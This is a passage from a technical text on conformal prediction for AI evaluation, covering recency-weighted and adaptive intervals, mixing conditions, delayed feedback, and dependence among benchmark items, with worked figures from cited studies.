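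Afrin and Shihab's experiments support these doubts. They took judges' stated probabilities on eight tasks, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and code generation, fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another. For the weighted version, they represented each question by its word and word-pair frequencies and trained a logistic regression to separate the two tasks. Weighting worked in constructed shifts where the assumptions held, but it failed on the real pairs of tasks. They trace the failure to the text representation. They fitted the weights on only 24 questions from one task and 16 from the other, so the weights were unlikely to be accurate.

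They also warn that such a failure doesn't prove that results for the same input have changed. The benchmark may instead lack some kinds of input, the model of the ratio may be wrong, or there may be too little data. A low effective sample size is a useful sign that the benchmark lacks some kinds of input, but a high one doesn't rule this out. If the classifier fails to detect the difference that matters, all the weights come out close to 1 and the effective sample size stays near 1,000.

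A small graded sample from deployment avoids most of these problems. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, a one-parameter correction fitted to 16 graded answers from the new task did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for a standard correction fitted on the old task. A small sample also works for estimating the mean score. With 200 independent, randomly chosen requests and reliable grades, the 90% confidence interval for deployed accuracy is about ±5 points, slightly narrower than the ±5.4 points from reweighting all 1,000 benchmark items. Using the deployment sample also requires no likelihood ratio and no assumption that the benchmark's results carry over.

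## Down-weighting old results when the drift is unknown

An evaluator who keeps grading a deployed model's answers soon has many more old results than new ones. The old results may no longer apply, because users, tools and the model itself change, often without notice. Likelihood-ratio weights cannot correct for this, because they require that only the mix of inputs changes and that this change is known. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, by Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, lets the evaluator choose the weights in advance, for example by the age of each result, and proves a limit on how far coverage can fall under any kind of drift.

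Suppose an evaluator grades 200 independent requests every day and forecasts each day's score. At 75% accuracy, a daily score has a standard deviation of about 3 points. Each day is one calibration case, and its nonconformity value is the absolute error of the forecast.

### Fixed weights and the swap bound

Each past case gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the new case gets a weight of 1. The masses and the threshold q then follow from the weights in the same way as with likelihood-ratio weights. The theorem limits the coverage gap, which is the promised coverage minus the true coverage:

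coverage gap ≤ Σᵢ (mass on case i) × d(Z, Zⁱ)

Here Z is the sequence of past cases and the new case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The distance d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. It is 0 if the swap leaves the joint distribution unchanged, and 1 if it is always possible to tell from the sequence whether the cases were swapped.

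For exchangeable data every distance is 0, so fixed weights do not reduce coverage if there is no drift. They make the intervals more variable, though, because they reduce the effective number of cases. With equal weights, the method is ordinary conformal prediction, and the theorem bounds how much coverage it can lose to drift.

The coverage gap can be small even when the sequence as a whole is far from exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give an example that amounts to a model whose accuracy alternates between, say, 49% and 51% from one item to the next. The pattern is clear in a long sequence, but swapping two results is hard to detect, so the coverage gap is at most 4 percentage points.

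The weights must not depend on the results, so an evaluator who tries several sets of weights and keeps the one with the narrowest interval loses the guarantee. The bound can help an evaluator choose sensible weights, but the evaluator cannot use it to calculate how much coverage a particular interval has lost, because the distances are unknown in practice.

### Why the bound holds

In any list of n + 1 values with the masses above, we call a position extreme if its value is larger than the list's weighted (1 − α)-quantile. By the definition of a quantile, the extreme positions have a total mass of at most α.

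Suppose we draw a position K at random, using the masses as probabilities, and swap the case at K with the new case. If the interval misses the new case, K must be an extreme position in the swapped list. In computing q, the mass of the last position is at infinity. In the swapped list, that mass is on the old value from position K, and K's mass is on the new value. Because no past case has more mass than the new one, the swap only moves mass downwards, so the quantile of the swapped list is no higher than q. A miss means that the new value is above q, so it is also above the swapped list's quantile and therefore extreme.

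The probability of a miss is thus at most

Σᵢ (mass on position i) × P(position i is extreme after swapping case i with the new one)

Replacing each swapped list with the original changes each probability by at most d(Z, Zⁱ). After these replacements, the weighted average of the probabilities is the expected total weight of the extreme positions in the original list, which is at most α. The chance of a miss is therefore at most α plus the weighted average of the distances.

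The argument uses only the nonconformity values, so the distance between the two lists of values can replace the distance between the two full data sets. The resulting bound is never looser and can be much tighter. Suppose users' prompts get longer every month, enough that a request's length reveals its date. The distance between the full data sets is then close to 1. If the forecast errors have the same distribution as before, the distance between the lists of errors is 0 and the interval keeps its coverage. This bound can still be loose when results depend on one another over time.

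### How fast to forget

For independent results, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case, because a swap changes two positions. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.001 in total variation per day, and a result that is k days old gets the weight ρᵏ. After a long run of results, the mass on that result is (1 − ρ)ρᵏ, the mass at infinity is 1 − ρ, and

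coverage gap ≤ Σₖ (1 − ρ)ρᵏ × 2 × 0.001k = 0.002ρ/(1 − ρ)

| ρ | Bound on the coverage gap | Guaranteed coverage at a 90% target | Mass at infinity | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.198 | 70.2% | 0.01 | 199 |
| 0.95 | 0.038 | 86.2% | 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 88.2% | 0.10 | 19 |

Down-weighting old results more steeply reduces the bound but leaves less data to set the interval's width. The last row of the table is useless because, with any finite number of past results, the mass at infinity exceeds 0.1, so a 90% interval is always infinite. With ρ = 0.95, the first finite interval requires 13 past results, which is over a year of monthly measurements.

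An evaluator who wants guaranteed coverage of 90% can raise the target to make up for the gap. With ρ = 0.95, the target has to be 93.8%, and the interval is still finite because the mass at infinity, 0.05, is below the new miss rate of 0.062. If the drift is faster than about 0.0013 per day, raising the target cannot give both a finite interval and a 90% guarantee for any value of ρ.

The exact shape of the weights matters less than how far back they reach. Weighting the last 199 days equally and ignoring earlier ones gives the same effective sample size as ρ = 0.99 and almost the same bound, 0.199.

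The actual loss of coverage can be much smaller than the worst-case bound. If the daily scores are roughly normal, a distance of 0.001 per day corresponds to a change in mean accuracy of about 0.008 points per day, or nearly 3 points a year. For ρ = 0.99, a direct calculation gives coverage of about 87% even if accuracy moves steadily away from a fixed forecast, while the bound guarantees only 70%. An evaluator who treats the bound as the actual loss would discard old results too quickly.

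### After a sudden model update

A new model version can change the distribution abruptly. If k results have come in since the update, the bound is the share of the weight still on older results, which is at most ρᵏ, so there is practically no guarantee immediately after the update. Reducing the bound to 5 percentage points takes 299 new results with ρ = 0.99 and 59 with ρ = 0.95.

Suppose an update doubles the standard deviation of the forecast errors, which are normal before and after. With ρ = 0.99 and a long history, coverage immediately drops from about 90% to 60%. After 100 days it is back to about 86%, although the bound still guarantees only 53%. If the update halves the standard deviation instead, the intervals are too wide for a while, so coverage is above its target.

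An evaluator who knows the date of the update can give all earlier results zero weight. The weights still count as fixed because the date does not depend on the results. A finite 90% interval then requires at least nine new results. If the provider does not announce its updates, the evaluator has to detect them. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a method that checks recent stretches of forecasts for coverage errors that are large for the length of the stretch. When the method finds one, it declares a drift and recalibrates on newer data.

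### Tests on simulated and electricity data

Barber and colleagues tested weights of 0.99ᵏ on simulated sequences of 2,000 cases and on records from the Australian electricity market. They used full conformal prediction with a linear regression, and in one version the regression also gave more weight to recent cases. To keep the theorem valid for that version, the method swaps the new case with a randomly chosen past one before it fits the regression. Split conformal prediction does not need this step. The target was 90%:

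| Data | Equal weights | Recency weights for the interval | Recency weights for interval and regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no drift | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Simulated, two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulated, steady drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity in random order | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

In the electricity test, the task was to predict the amount of electricity transferred between New South Wales and Victoria from prices and demand in both states. The data were 3,444 half-hourly morning records from a period of two and a half years. Equal weights did worst in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier than before. When the records were shuffled, all three methods came close to 90% coverage, so the shortfall came from the drift. Compared with equal weights, weighting only the interval made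 it 7% wider on average, while weighting the regression as well made it 7% narrower because a regression weighted toward recent data predicted better.

Fixed weights helped less in a test on the 2020 US presidential election, which used counties in the Eastern time zone for calibration and all other counties for testing. Weights based on how similar the counties were in 2016 raised coverage from 74% to 82%, or to 84% with a weighted regression. When no past case closely resembles the new ones, no choice of weights can fully restore coverage.

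### Adaptive conformal inference

An evaluator who sees each outcome soon after forecasting it can also correct the interval as misses occur. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ and update it after every forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it covered, and γ is the step size. The next interval uses the (1 − αₜ₊₁)-quantile of past nonconformity values. For a 90% target and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits offset one miss, so αₜ stays level only if a tenth of the intervals miss.

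The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If αₜ falls below 0, the method reports the whole range of outcomes, which cannot miss. If αₜ rises above 1, it reports the empty set, which always misses. These two rules keep αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ. After T forecasts,

number of misses − 0.1T = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T

If α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is between −181 and 21, so 1,000 forecasts can include at most 121 misses, or 12.1%. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one designed by an adversary. The published bound is symmetric and uses the larger absolute value, so it puts the miss rate within 181/T of 10%.

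Long-run coverage of 90% does not ensure that the next interval has a 90% chance of covering. A method that repeatedly reports the whole range nine times and then the empty set once has exactly 90% coverage in the long run, but its intervals are worthless. Misses can also cluster: if a model update makes every finite interval miss, adaptive conformal inference can miss 23 times in a row before αₜ falls below 0.

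Gibbs and Candès bound the coverage error at a single step, but only under further assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) lists three of them: the size of the shift is known, an unobserved Markov process generates the data, and nobody refits the predictor. It argues that none of these is realistic and presents a version of the method that works without them. Its result still gives a bound on short-term coverage only if coverage changes smoothly with the working miss rate.

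A strict long-run guarantee also has a drawback when there is no drift. Even with a perfect 90% interval, the number of misses varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 30 over 10,000 independent forecasts. Adaptive conformal inference allows at most 21 more misses than expected, which is less than one standard deviation, so it has to keep widening and narrowing the interval even if the right width never changes. With a larger step size, the method reacts faster to real changes, but these swings are bigger.

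Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out when a long-run guarantee must worsen coverage at individual steps. Suppose a method must keep its long-run miss rate within some margin of the target on every possible sequence. If the margin shrinks no faster than 1/√T, the method can be about as accurate on independent data as ordinary split conformal prediction. If it shrinks faster, coverage at individual steps must get worse. Their method uses the ordinary conformal interval unless the next miss or hit would break the limit. It reports the whole range to prevent a miss and the empty set to prevent a hit, so the long-run guarantee still relies on uninformative intervals at those steps.

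Evidence on whether fixed or adaptive weighting works better in practice is mixed. In *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) compared several methods on nine public time series. Simple recency weights with a small-sample correction missed the coverage target by 3.9 points on average, compared with 9.0 for adaptive conformal inference. But Opoku and Banahene made this comparison after seeing their main results, in which two more elaborate adaptive methods had the best calibration. They recommend trying adaptive methods first.

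### Outcomes that arrive late

Adaptive conformal inference requires checking whether each interval contained the true value before making the next one. But human grades may take days, and nobody can check a 24-hour forecast until 24 hours have passed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that with a delay of τ steps, the method behaves like τ separate copies that take turns. Each copy updates only once every τ steps and can build up its own excess of misses.

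When an evaluator makes a 24-hour forecast every hour, the limit of 21 excess misses therefore becomes 24 × 21 = 504. The delay raises the number of hourly forecasts needed to guarantee a miss rate of at most 11% from 2,100 (about three months) to 50,400 (almost six years).

In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the delay had no effect when the forecast errors were independent and their distribution stayed the same, since there was nothing to adapt to. After sudden changes in the errors, longer delays led to deeper drops in coverage, but the drops did not consistently last longer.

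### Fifty agents scored every hour

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, applied these methods to 50 AI agents, such as coding assistants and systems that operate a web browser. Every hour they calculated a composite quality index between 0 and 1 for each agent, and they forecast the index up to 72 hours ahead. The forecast is the current value, moved slightly towards an average (by about 7% of the difference for a 24-hour forecast). They used 70% of the history for training and the rest for calibration. The results for split conformal intervals with an 80% target were:

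| Forecast horizon | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 0.016 |
| 6 hours | 83% | 0.044 |
| 24 hours | 81% | 0.098 |
| 48 hours | 80% | 0.152 |
| 72 hours | 79% | 0.195 |

At 24 hours, coverage was within 2 points of the target at every target level tested. Intervals based on a normal distribution were too wide at short horizons, with 94% coverage at one hour, but did about as well as conformal intervals at 48 and 72 hours.

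These averages include long quiet periods. Gao and colleagues used adaptive conformal inference for new releases, which are a harder test. After a release of the coding assistant Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to their earlier width over 48 hours. Split conformal and normal intervals kept the same width and lost coverage. In stable periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than the split conformal ones. The paper mentions similar widening at weekends and on holidays but gives detailed results only for the Windsurf release.

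The paper's update formula also assumes faster feedback than a live system would have. It uses the outcome of each forecast in the next hour, even if the forecast is for a day ahead. This is possible with stored data, but a live system would have to wait for the outcome, so the method may respond faster in the test than in live use.

Gao and colleagues report that coverage for 24-hour forecasts averaged 80.4% across the 50 agents, with 90% of the agents between 72% and 90% and five volatile agents below 75%. In another analysis, they classify 35 agents as stable and 15 as volatile, based on how much online platforms disagree about them. The volatile agents average 64.6% in that analysis, and 11 of the 15 are below 75%. The two sets of figures are incompatible, because if the stable agents average 80%, as the paper states, and the volatile ones 64.6%, the overall average is 75.4%, not 80.4%.

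By either account, intervals with the right average coverage can be too narrow for the agents whose index changes most. Calibrating the stable and volatile groups separately raised average coverage in the volatile group to 80.4%, with intervals 22% wider. Coverage was still below 75% for two of the 15 volatile agents.

### What the composite index measures

These intervals are forecasts of the index, and the index is only partly about how well an agent works. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, define it as a weighted average of four parts:

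- 35% is the average of the agent's published benchmark scores, or 0.5 if it has none.
- 25% is adoption, based on GitHub stars, package downloads and installations in a popular code editor.
- 20% is the tone of posts about the agent on social media and developer forums.
- 20% is the health of the project, which includes the number of contributors, the share of reported issues closed and the time since the last update.

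Only 11 of the 50 agents had a published score on SWE-bench Verified, and the correlation between the index and that score was 0.03. One reason is that closed products with no public code, package or editor extension get zero for adoption, however many people use them. OpenAI Codex, for example, had the second-highest SWE-bench score of the 11 and an adoption value of zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the disagreement with benchmarks comes from limits on what they can observe, and they say the index is neither a ground-truth ranking nor a substitute for capability benchmarks.

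The index contains some information about popularity that does not come from the adoption data. Among 35 agents with public code, the benchmark and sentiment parts together had a correlation of 0.52 with GitHub stars. But a 72-hour interval of 0.57 to 0.64 for Claude Code, one of the agents in the study, is a range for its index three days later, not an error bar on the share of tasks it completes.

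The definition of the index may account for some of the widening after releases. The index includes a credit for recent updates that falls to zero over 60 days and returns in full with the next update, so a release can immediately raise the index by as much as 0.06. Half the average width of a 24-hour interval is only 0.049. A release can therefore push the index outside its interval, and cause adaptive conformal inference to widen the next intervals, even if the agent's performance hasn't changed.

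## Stationarity and mixing in sequences of results

Weighting results by age helps when their distribution drifts, but neighbouring results can depend on one another even without drift. If an outage or a wave of unusual requests lowers a model's daily score for a week, the forecast errors on those days will be similar. The swap bound is of little use here because swapping today's error with one from three months ago puts both next to days they do not resemble, which makes the swap easy to detect and the bound large.

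Ordinary split conformal prediction nevertheless often has nearly the right coverage on such data. Statisticians have explained this for sequences that are stationary and mixing. A sequence is stationary if its joint distribution stays the same after any shift in time, and mixing if the dependence between results approaches zero as the time between them grows. Results from benchmarks and deployed systems can violate both conditions.

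### Strong and beta mixing in a moving average

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, use a moving average as their example. Let Wᵢ be an independent standard normal draw for each day i. The error on day i is the sum of that day's draw and the draws of the t days before:

error on day i = Wᵢ + Wᵢ₋₁ + … + Wᵢ₋ₜ

With t = 6, each draw affects the errors of seven days. Errors one day apart share six of their seven draws and have a correlation of 6/7, while errors six days apart share one and have a correlation of 1/7. Errors seven or more days apart share none, so they are independent.

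Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, reviews several measures of how dependence fades. Two of them matter most for conformal prediction. Both compare the past with the future after a gap of τ results:

- The strong mixing coefficient α(τ), unrelated to the miss rate α, is the largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)| for any past event A and any event B after the gap. It cannot exceed 1/4.
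- The beta mixing coefficient β(τ) is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of past and future and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is at least twice α(τ).

A sequence is strongly mixing if α(τ) goes to zero as the gap τ grows, and beta mixing if β(τ) does. Beta mixing implies strong mixing, but not the reverse. In the moving average with t = 6, two neighbouring errors are both positive with probability 0.414, compared with 0.25 under independence, so α(0) is at least 0.164 and β(0) at least 0.33. For errors six days apart, the probability exceeds 0.25 by only 0.023. Both coefficients are zero once the gap is six results or more.

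Some sequences with rapidly fading correlations are not mixing. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, start with a random number between 0 and 1. At each step they add the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and halve the total. The correlation between values h steps apart is 2⁻ʰ. But the coin tosses are the binary digits of the current value, latest first, so the exact current value determines all the earlier ones, and α(τ) stays at 1/4 for every gap τ. On a closely related sequence, the coverage of split conformal prediction still stayed close to its 90% target, at 88.8% with 32 calibration cases and 90.2% with 4,096. Mixing is therefore sufficient but not necessary for good coverage.

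### Why split conformal prediction works on time series

The threshold q is a quantile of many past errors, and the next error depends strongly on only the most recent of them. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024) use this in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* to bound the loss of coverage. The share of calibration errors below a threshold must be close to its expected value, and the new case must be nearly independent of the data used to fit the predictor. Coverage falls short of its target by no more than the combined departures from these two requirements.

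The coverage proof for stationary beta-mixing data divides the n calibration results into consecutive blocks and keeps every other block. If the blocks are longer than the mixing time, which is the gap at which dependence becomes negligible, the kept blocks are nearly independent. The calibration set then has about n/(mixing time) independent parts, and the sampling error of a proportion shrinks with the square root of that number. The loss of coverage is therefore of the order of √(mixing time/n), up to logarithmic factors. The blocks are used only in the proof, so the conformal procedure does not change.

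In a simulation, each value was λ times the previous one plus independent noise, and three kinds of machine-learning model predicted the next value from the previous 11. With a 90% target, coverage stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99 and dropped substantially only around 0.999. This is a fairly easy test, because a model that learns λ has independent errors even though the values are strongly dependent.

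Barber and Pananjady's simulation keeps the dependence in the errors by giving the procedure the true regression function, so that its errors are exactly the moving average above. They ran a million trials for each setting. Coverage was 90% for t = 0 and lower for every other t they tried, and the loss looked proportional to t/n. For t = 6 and n = 200, t/n is 0.03, while the square-root rate gives 0.17.

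### The switch coefficient

To explain the faster rate, Barber and Pananjady replace the swap of two cases with a switch of whole segments. Write S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ for the nonconformity values in order, where the last belongs to the new case. For a position k and a gap τ, form two lists by deleting τ values from the sequence:

- One list keeps the sequence in its original order, but omits the τ values just before the last k.
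- The other omits the τ values just after the first k, and moves those first k to the end.

With ten values, k = 3 and τ = 5, the original-order list is (S₁, S₂, S₈, S₉, S₁₀), which ends with the new value, and the switched list is (S₉, S₁₀, S₁, S₂, S₃), which ends with the value from position k. If fewer than k + τ + 1 values are available, each list is an unbroken run of n + 1 − τ values with the same last value as before. The switch coefficient Ψ(k, τ) is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists, and Ψ̄(τ) is its average over all positions k.

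In the example, both lists consist of two adjacent values followed by three adjacent values. Under stationarity, the pairs have the same distribution in both lists, and so do the triples. The joint distributions of the lists can therefore differ only in the dependence between the pair and the triple across the gap of five. If dependence ends within that gap, the switch coefficient is zero. The swap in the earlier bound would have separated a value from its neighbours.

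For a fixed predictor that does not use earlier results, the theorem states that for every τ

coverage ≥ 1 − α − τ/(n + 1) − Ψ̄(τ)

We can prove the theorem by counting ranks. If the interval misses, at most α(n + 1) of the values, including the new one, are at least as large as the new one. Deleting τ values cannot raise that number. Replacing the original-order list with the switched list changes the probability that the last value is this extreme by at most Ψ(k, τ). The last value is now Sₖ, and if at most α(n + 1) values in the switched list are at least as large as Sₖ, then at most α(n + 1) + τ values in the full sequence are. At most α(n + 1) + τ positions k can satisfy this, so averaging over k bounds the chance of a miss by α + τ/(n + 1) + Ψ̄(τ).

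The theorem does not require stationarity. If the sequence is stationary, Ψ̄(τ) is at most 2β(τ), so for the moving average, choosing τ = t gives a loss of at most t/(n + 1), or 3.0 points for t = 6 and 200 days. If β(τ) shrinks geometrically, the best gap τ grows only logarithmically with n. With β(τ) = 0.8^τ and n = 1,000, the best gap is 27 and the loss is at most 3.2 points.

A predictor that uses the last L results makes the nonconformity values depend on one another even if the data are exchangeable. The bound for stationary data then becomes (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ), which is 6.7 points for the 200 days if L is 7. In practice such a predictor may still do better, because it can remove much of the dependence from the errors. Fitting the predictor on earlier results from the same sequence also raises the bound slightly, from 3.0 to 3.4 points for the moving average without memory.

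These bounds cannot be improved much in general. Barber and Pananjady construct stationary sequences on which a 90% interval loses coverage equal to almost a quarter of the bound. They also prove that, if there are no ties, dependence can raise coverage above its usual upper limit by no more than the same bound.

Strong mixing alone gives a much weaker result. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) bounds the coverage error at a rate of about n^(−1/3), with a factor of 16 in front and another constant that depends on the strength of the dependence. With 1,000 cases, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points unless that constant is below about 0.01.

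### Intervals that depend on recent errors

An interval with the right average coverage can still miss too often in turbulent weeks and too rarely in calm ones. KOWCPI, the method in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (Lee, Xu and Xie, 2024), adapts to such periods by looking for similar stretches in the past:

1. For each past forecast error, take the w errors just before it.
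2. Compare these with the latest w errors, and give the past error more weight the closer the match. A bandwidth h sets how close a match must be to count.
3. Adjust the weights so that the weighted average of the past stretches matches the latest one.
4. Take two weighted quantiles of the past errors whose levels are 90 percentage points apart, choosing the pair that gives the shortest interval, and add them to the forecast.

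After a run of large errors, the interval mainly reflects the errors that followed earlier such runs. The weights depend on the data and place no mass at infinity, so the exact guarantees for weighted conformal prediction do not apply. Lee, Xu and Xie bound the marginal coverage gap by comparing their weights with ideal ones, but computing the ideal weights would require knowing the joint distribution of the errors in every possible order.

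They also prove that conditional coverage approaches 90% as the number of past errors grows. They assume that the errors are stationary and strongly mixing, with α(τ) shrinking faster than 1/τ². The distribution of the next error must change smoothly with the latest w errors, and stretches similar to those w errors must keep occurring. The bandwidth must go to zero, but slowly enough that the number of close matches keeps growing.

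The weights use only past errors, so coverage is right for each value of the predictor's inputs only if those inputs contain no information about the next error beyond what the latest w errors provide. Increasing w makes this more plausible, but it also makes it harder to find earlier stretches of errors that resemble the latest one. With the best bandwidth, the coverage error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(w + 4)), so halving it takes about six times as much data for w = 1 and 128 times as much for w = 10.

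In tests on three public series with a 90% target, KOWCPI had good coverage and the narrowest intervals of the methods that reached it:

| Method | Electricity: coverage, width | Wind: coverage, width | Solar: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOWCPI | 90%, 0.22 | 91%, 2.41 | 90%, 48.8 |
| Same idea without step 3 | 89%, 0.31 | 95%, 3.58 | 41%, 20.1 |
| Split conformal | 87%, 0.30 | 86%, 8.20 | 89%, 142.0 |
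| Adaptive conformal inference | 89%, 0.32 | 88%, 8.26 | 89%, 143.9 |

The gains were largest where volatility changed a lot and recent errors reflected the change. An evaluator could use the method on a long record of daily scores, but it is unsuitable for individual right-or-wrong items because their errors take only a few values and their order is usually arbitrary.

### Realized coverage and long memory

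All these bounds concern the probability of covering the next outcome. An evaluator who has checked a month of forecasts also wants to know whether 80% coverage in that month could be bad luck. Zhai and colleagues answer this for a procedure that calibrates once, on n results, and then makes intervals for the next m. They define realized coverage as the share of those m outcomes that the intervals contain. If dependence fades fast enough, this share is approximately normal around 90% for large n and m, with

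standard error = σ × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here σ² is the variance of a single hit-or-miss result plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later ones. For independent results σ is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, so 200 calibration days and 30 new days give a standard error of 5.9 points. Coverage of 80% is then 1.7 standard errors below the target, which looks suspicious. If dependence doubles σ, it is only 0.85 standard errors below, which is unremarkable. (A month is short for a large-sample approximation, so these figures are rough.)

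Zhai and colleagues estimate σ by cutting the calibration period into blocks and measuring how much the share of hits varies between them, much as a clustered standard error treats each topic as one observation. They tested this on two models of changing volatility, with 524,288 results each for calibration and testing. A test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate had rates of 5.5% and 5.6% with the block estimate, but 16% and 32% with the formula for independent results. With only 512 results, the block estimate's rates were 11% and 13%, and a small-sample correction lowered them to 4.8% and 6.2%.

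The formula fails if the covariances between hits shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. Zhai and colleagues study this long-memory case for errors that are weighted sums of all past normally distributed shocks, where the weight on a shock j steps back shrinks as j^(−b). For b between 0.5 and 0.75, realized coverage is no longer approximately normally distributed, and its error shrinks only as n^(1 − 2b). At b = 0.6, halving the error requires 32 times as much data. Even with about a million results each for calibration and testing, the middle 95% of realized coverage ran from 84.3% to 94.0%. For independent results, it would run from 89.9% to 90.1%.

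To fix this, they repeat the whole procedure, both calibration and check, on many shorter stretches of the calibration data. With a million results and b = 0.6, a nominal 5% test of this kind raised false alarms 5.7% of the time, while two standard methods for dependent data did so about 44% of the time. On hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England, realized coverage was 91.2%. The test for exchangeable data rejected the hypothesis that the true coverage level was 90%, but theirs did not. The theory still assumes stationarity, and long memory can be hard to distinguish from drift in a few months of evaluation data.

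### A benchmark listed topic by topic

Benchmark items have no natural order, but an evaluator can choose one. If the suite's 1,000 items are listed topic by topic, dependence ends after at most 20 items, as in a moving average. For an item from a new topic, Barber and Pananjady's rate then suggests a loss of coverage of the order of 20/1,000, or 2 points. The older rate suggests √(20/1,000), or 14 points. (A random new item from the same 50 topics needs no such bound.)

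The 14-point figure leaves out constants that matter. For 1,000 independent cases, Oliveira and colleagues' formula guarantees at most 84% coverage, although the rank argument proves 90%. For 50 independent topics, the formula guarantees only about 67%.

The 2 points come from the bound in terms of β(τ), which has a small constant but requires the list to be stationary. Items 1 and 2 share a topic, while items 20 and 21 do not, so shifting the list by one place changes its joint distribution. The list is therefore not stationary, and the bound does not apply. The theorem still applies, but switching segments usually moves the boundaries between topics, so the switch coefficient may not be zero.

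Counting ranks gives nearly the same answer without stationarity. Suppose the new item belongs to a 51st topic of 20 items, and all 51 topics are exchangeable, as are the items within each. If the interval misses the new value, at most 99 of the 1,000 calibration values are at least as large as it. Including the new topic's 20 items raises that count to at most 119 of 1,020. The new item is equally likely to be any of the 1,020, so the chance of a miss is at most 11.7%, and coverage is at least 88.3%.

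This calculation assumes equal topic sizes, a predictor that does not use earlier results from the old topics, and a new topic from the same population as the old ones.

Realized coverage can vary widely from one check to another even when average coverage is close to 90%. If hits and misses are correlated within topics at the suite's value of 0.1, σ² is 2.9 times its value for independent items. With 200 items from ten new topics, realized coverage then has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points instead of 2.3.

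### Effects shared by the whole suite

Dependence that ends after one topic is harmless in a long enough list, but an effect shared by every item correlates items 1 and 1,000 as strongly as items 1 and 2, so the sequence is not mixing. For example, one person may have written all the items in a style that suits the model, or one answer key may reject correct answers in an unusual format.

A stationary strongly mixing sequence is also ergodic, as Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021) note in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*. For benchmark results, the average therefore converges to a fixed number as items are added. If one author writes all the items, the average instead converges to the model's accuracy on that author's items, which would be different for another author.

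Suppose differences between authors shift the model's accuracy by a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the score, as an estimate for the whole population of authors, rises from 2.3 to 5.5 points, and the 90% half-width rises from 3.8 to 9.1. Ten times as many topics by the same author would reduce the half-width only to 8.3 points, and no number of topics could bring it below 8.2. The clustered standard error would not include this variation, because it measures differences between topics and the author's effect is the same in all of them.

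Economists have the same problem when a shock affects everyone at once. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (2015) explains that variation between people in a single period is not enough for consistent estimates if such a shock affects their decisions. With N units observed over T periods, *Panel Quantile Regression with Common Shocks* (2026) finds that the error shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/√(NT). Adding periods helps because each brings a new shock, and adding authors to a benchmark would help for the same reason.

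In *Cross-Section Regression with Common Shocks*, Andrews (2005) finds that when observations share common shocks, the usual tests and confidence intervals remain valid under some conditions and fail badly under others. A strict answer key is a common shock to benchmark scores, but if it lowers two models' scores by the same number of points, the difference between them is unchanged.

An item generator can favor one model over another, so its effect does not cancel when their scores are compared. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three language models each write 200 texts per language for a translation test and told them to vary the topic, length and style. Each model's texts resembled one another, even on different topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. When each model also judged the translations, all three ranked themselves first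 on average. When an independent quality measure was used instead, the models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on their own texts than on those of the other two. The study used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But having the same model write 2,000 texts instead of 200 would not remove it.

How much coverage a conformal interval loses depends on who writes the new item. If the same author writes it, the old and new items can be exchangeable, in which case the interval keeps its coverage. The switch coefficient is then zero even though β(τ) stays large, which is one advantage over mixing coefficients. If someone else writes the new item, the calibration items share an effect that the new one lacks. Suppose an evaluator forecasts 75% accuracy on each new topic and calibrates on very many topics by one author. The observed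 accuracies have a standard deviation of 16.5 points, so the 90% interval extends about 27 points either side of the forecast. With normal errors and the author effect above, it covers only 87% of another author's topics. The loss is smaller than for the mean score because most of the error comes from differences between topics.

Evaluators cannot rely on the data to rule out an effect shared by every item. Khaleghi and Lugosi show how to estimate mixing coefficients from a single long sequence, but their method assumes that the sequence is stationary and ergodic, which already excludes such an effect. Evaluators have to judge from how the benchmark was built whether anything is common to the whole suite.

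### New model versions and new users

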